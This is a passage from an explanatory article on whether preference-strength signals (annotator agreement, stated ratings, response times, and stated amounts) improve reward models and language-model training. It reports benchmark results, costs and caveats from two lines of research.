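All the ranking models made three passes over the training data. Adding agreement raised scores on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, mostly in safety, mathematics and a difficult category called Ties. On the original RewardBench, it raised the score from 78.4 to 80.0. Scores on RewardBench 2 varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 2.7 without agreement and 2.3 with it. If a developer trained one model each way, the model trained with agreement would therefore score higher on RewardBench 2 about 80% of the time.

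Agreement helped only once there was enough data. With 10% of the training pairs, the agreement model scored 30.0 against the baseline's 33.2. With 20% the two were level, and with 70% the agreement model already matched the baseline's final score. One might expect the opposite pattern if the main benefit of strength were to make up for a shortage of comparisons.

Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.414). A rating with two levels can rank a pair of comparisons only when one is rated clear and the other slight. Annotators gave more slight ratings than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with one of the other rating, and they trained the model just as they would have under the Bradley–Terry loss.

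Using response times lowered the score by 5.4 points, to about the level of a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues took agreement as the best available guide to true strength and found that its correlation with response time was only −0.08 within each annotator's work. Response time correlated much more strongly with the length of the replies, at 0.47. The recorded times also included the minutes annotators spent rating separate qualities and writing justifications, so the result is based on a poor measurement of response time. Shorter tasks might give a better one.

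On MultiPref, training for a third pass without strength lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 70.9%, which suggests that the model had begun to memorise its training pairs. Training with random rankings gave higher accuracy than 70.9%, probably because they pull the predicted strengths towards one another, which discourages extreme scores. Much of ResponseRank's apparent gain on this test could therefore come from preventing memorisation, and a developer could get most of it by stopping after two passes. The gain on RewardBench 2 is different, because random rankings lowered that score.

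### How clean the signal has to be

To test how much noise the method tolerates, Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the agreement scores of some of the comparisons. When half the scores were shuffled, the model performed worse than the baseline. Rankings of just two comparisons were much less affected, although they gained less from unshuffled scores. Longer rankings contain more information about strength, so they also do more damage when that information is wrong. Missing scores were less harmful than wrong ones. Removing about three quarters of the strength data lowered the result on RewardBench 2 to the baseline but not below it.

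A developer could also use agreement without any ranking by lowering the Bradley–Terry model's target probability from 100%. An agreement score of 0.625, for instance, becomes a target of 0.5 + 0.625 / 2, or about 81%. These soft labels raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points (p = 0.314). Using the average opinion of the four annotators as the target lowered it by 0.4 points (p = 0.694). Neither change was significant, so the 3-point gain also depended on how the model used the extra judgments.

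Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from how ResponseRank sorts comparisons into training batches. Giving the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same batches raised its MultiPref accuracy by 0.9 points but made no significant difference on RewardBench 2.

### The cost of agreement

To reach the same score, the agreement model needed 30% fewer pairs than the baseline. But each pair required four judgments instead of one, so the model used about 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

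Four judgments on each of a quarter of the pairs cost as much as one judgment on every pair, so the results for smaller training sets allow a comparison at equal cost. The agreement model scored 37.7 with 20% of the pairs and 41.2 with 30%, so it would have scored about 39 with a quarter. The baseline scored 52.6 with one judgment on every pair. At this scale, a developer paying for new data would do better to buy more pairs than more opinions on the same ones.

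That advice could change with larger datasets. The baseline gained only a point when its data grew from 80% to 100% of the training set, and once extra pairs add almost nothing, repeated judgments may be a better use of the annotation budget. A developer who already has several judgments per pair can use their agreement at no extra annotation cost. Kaufmann and colleagues treat agreement as a proof of concept for what a strong signal could do.

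The researchers also chose their training settings by hand while looking at scores on RewardBench 2, the benchmark with the clearest gain. This can inflate absolute scores. It is less likely to have produced the difference between the methods, because both used the same settings and the search was small. The researchers later varied six settings and found that the chosen values suited both methods. Still, a test on a benchmark not used in development would be more convincing.

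### From reward models to behaviour

A better reward model matters only if the system trained on it behaves better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in four simulated control tasks, three with moving robots and one with a car merging onto a motorway. They compared 5,000 pairs of short recordings by their true rewards and used the exact differences as preference strengths, so the strengths contained no error. They then trained each system five times on the learned rewards.

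| Task | Final reward, Bradley–Terry | Final reward, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 168 |
| Walker2d | 2,532 | 2,364 |
| Motorway merge | 11.6 | 12.1 |

The dramatic result for Swimmer is the least certain, with a 95% interval of about 200 points on either side of ResponseRank's figure. In Walker2d, ResponseRank fell further behind when the rewards were very noisy. In the motorway task, Bradley–Terry and ResponseRank ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly (84.5% and 84.3%), yet the car did slightly better with ResponseRank at all four noise levels. Better estimates of the distances between rewards may have helped the car compare stretches of driving, though five runs per condition are too few to be sure. Kaufmann and colleagues leave the corresponding test for language models, full-scale training, to future work.

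### Training on stated amounts

Researchers had asked people before to give the strength of their preferences as a number. In 2021, Nils Wilde and co-authors proposed scale feedback for teaching robots. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, a person compares two options by moving a slider between −1 and 1, and the slider's distance from the middle is supposed to be proportional to the difference in reward. In other methods, people say which of two comparisons is easier to judge, or sort items into tiers and state how far apart the tiers are.

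Whitfill and Slocum released their 25,000 payment judgments as a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The replies come from two public collections, and each pair used in training was judged by only one of the five annotators. On a small separate set, the annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Some annotators gave amounts of money, others gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines the two.

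They trained language models on these amounts with a regression version of direct preference optimisation, and compared them with models trained on choices alone. As a first check, they tested how well the models predicted the amounts for new pairs. The regression models' mean squared error was 56% lower than that of the choice-only models. This shows that the amounts weren't pure noise, but it is a modest test, since a model trained to predict amounts should predict them better than one trained on something else.

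A more telling experiment tested whether amounts for single replies predict a preference between whole models. Each of the 401 cases used two models that differed on only three prompts, so an annotator could reasonably say which one she preferred overall. Training adjusted a single number, which set each model's share in a mixture of the two. A method counted as right if it gave more weight to a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other. Regression on amounts was right in 90.3% of cases and the choice-only method in 83.3%.

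The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Only regression was right in 32 of these, only the choice-only method was right in 4, and both were right in the other 12 because the annotator liked the models equally. So when the order of replies was not enough to identify the right model, stated amounts usually were. But the order was enough in most cases, even though the theorem about hospitals and publishers shows that it can't always be.

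The gain may be somewhat exaggerated because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that had looked promising. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of real training, where adjusting billions of parameters for one prompt changes the replies to others.

The second experiment included that part but used no human annotators. An existing reward model supplied the preferences, and the regression used that model's exact score differences. The resulting language model earned a 50% higher average reward than the choice-only model, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the choice-only model did after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences. Because the strengths were perfectly accurate, this result is closer to the best a developer could hope for than to what she should expect with annotators.

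### Better prediction and better priorities

The third experiment used the real amounts and ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model. It distinguished better prediction, where the model picks the preferred reply in more new pairs, from better prioritization, where the model is right on the pairs that matter most, even if it is right no more often overall.

At the main setting, regression predicted 51.6% of held-out pairs correctly, almost the same as the choice-only method's 51.1%. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Whitfill and Slocum also asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate how important each difference was, which provides a check independent of the annotators' own amounts. With pairs weighted by those ratings, regression led 49.0% to 46.0%. It also led when one reply was better in substance, 47.2% to 44.8%, but trailed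 on matters of style, 55.6% to 66.7%.

The regression model lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as one would expect if including strength made training focus on the stronger preferences. A developer who counted only correctly ranked pairs would see almost no reason to collect data on preference strength.

But guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so neither model had learned much about which reply people prefer. The results also depended heavily on β, a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original one:

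| β | Choices: all pairs equal | Amounts: all pairs equal | Choices: weighted by amount | Amounts: weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum take this table as evidence that regression's advantage is robust, and regression does lead in every weighted comparison. But changing β affects the results far more than changing the method does at the main setting. At β = 0.25, both methods do much worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the training or the measurement. At β = 0.01, regression is 15 points ahead even when all pairs count equally, so at that setting the amounts improved prediction as well as priorities. The experiment gives no error bars, and it cleanly separates better prediction from better priorities only at some settings.

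On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's replies beat GPT-4's, the model trained with regression won 5.9% of the time and the model trained with the choice-only method won 3.8%. This is a 55% relative increase, but both models lost nearly all their comparisons. Their scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point, which is reasonable because annotators' amounts contain little information about facts the model doesn't already know.

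### Comparing the gains

The next table lists the main results. The gains are in different units, so their sizes can't be ranked directly.

| Signal | Loss | Test | Gain over choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated response times | Ranking | New simulated choices | 1.4 to 4.4 points |
| Real response times | Ranking | RewardBench 2 | −5.4 points |
| Clear or slight preference | Ranking | RewardBench 2 | 0.6 points, not significant |
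| Agreement of four annotators | Soft labels | RewardBench 2 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Agreement of four annotators | Ranking | RewardBench 2 | 3.0 points |
| Stated amounts | Regression | Choice between two models | 7.0 points |
| Stated amounts | Regression | Held-out pairs, all equal | 0.5 points |
| Stated amounts | Regression | Held-out pairs, weighted by amount | 3.9 points |
| Stated amounts | Regression | Arena-Hard | 2.1 points |

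The quality of the strength signal mattered more than the loss function. With the same ranking method, dataset and benchmark, results ranged from a gain of 3.0 points to a drop of 5.4, depending only on the proxy used for preference strength. The signal that was easiest to obtain was the one that lowered the score. Sawarni and colleagues got much better results from response times, but they simulated both the choices and the times.

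Training on stated amounts helps most on tests that reward good priorities. At the main setting, it brings almost no gain when every pair counts equally. RewardBench 2 doesn't measure whether training on agreement also improves priorities, because its score doesn't depend on how much people would mind each mistake. Agreement may be a poor guide to priorities, since annotators agree about spelling slips as readily as about dangerous advice. Neither line of research has yet used the other's tests. Training a ranking model on stated amounts, and scoring the agreement model on pairs weighted by importance, would show whether one signal can improve both ranking and priorities.
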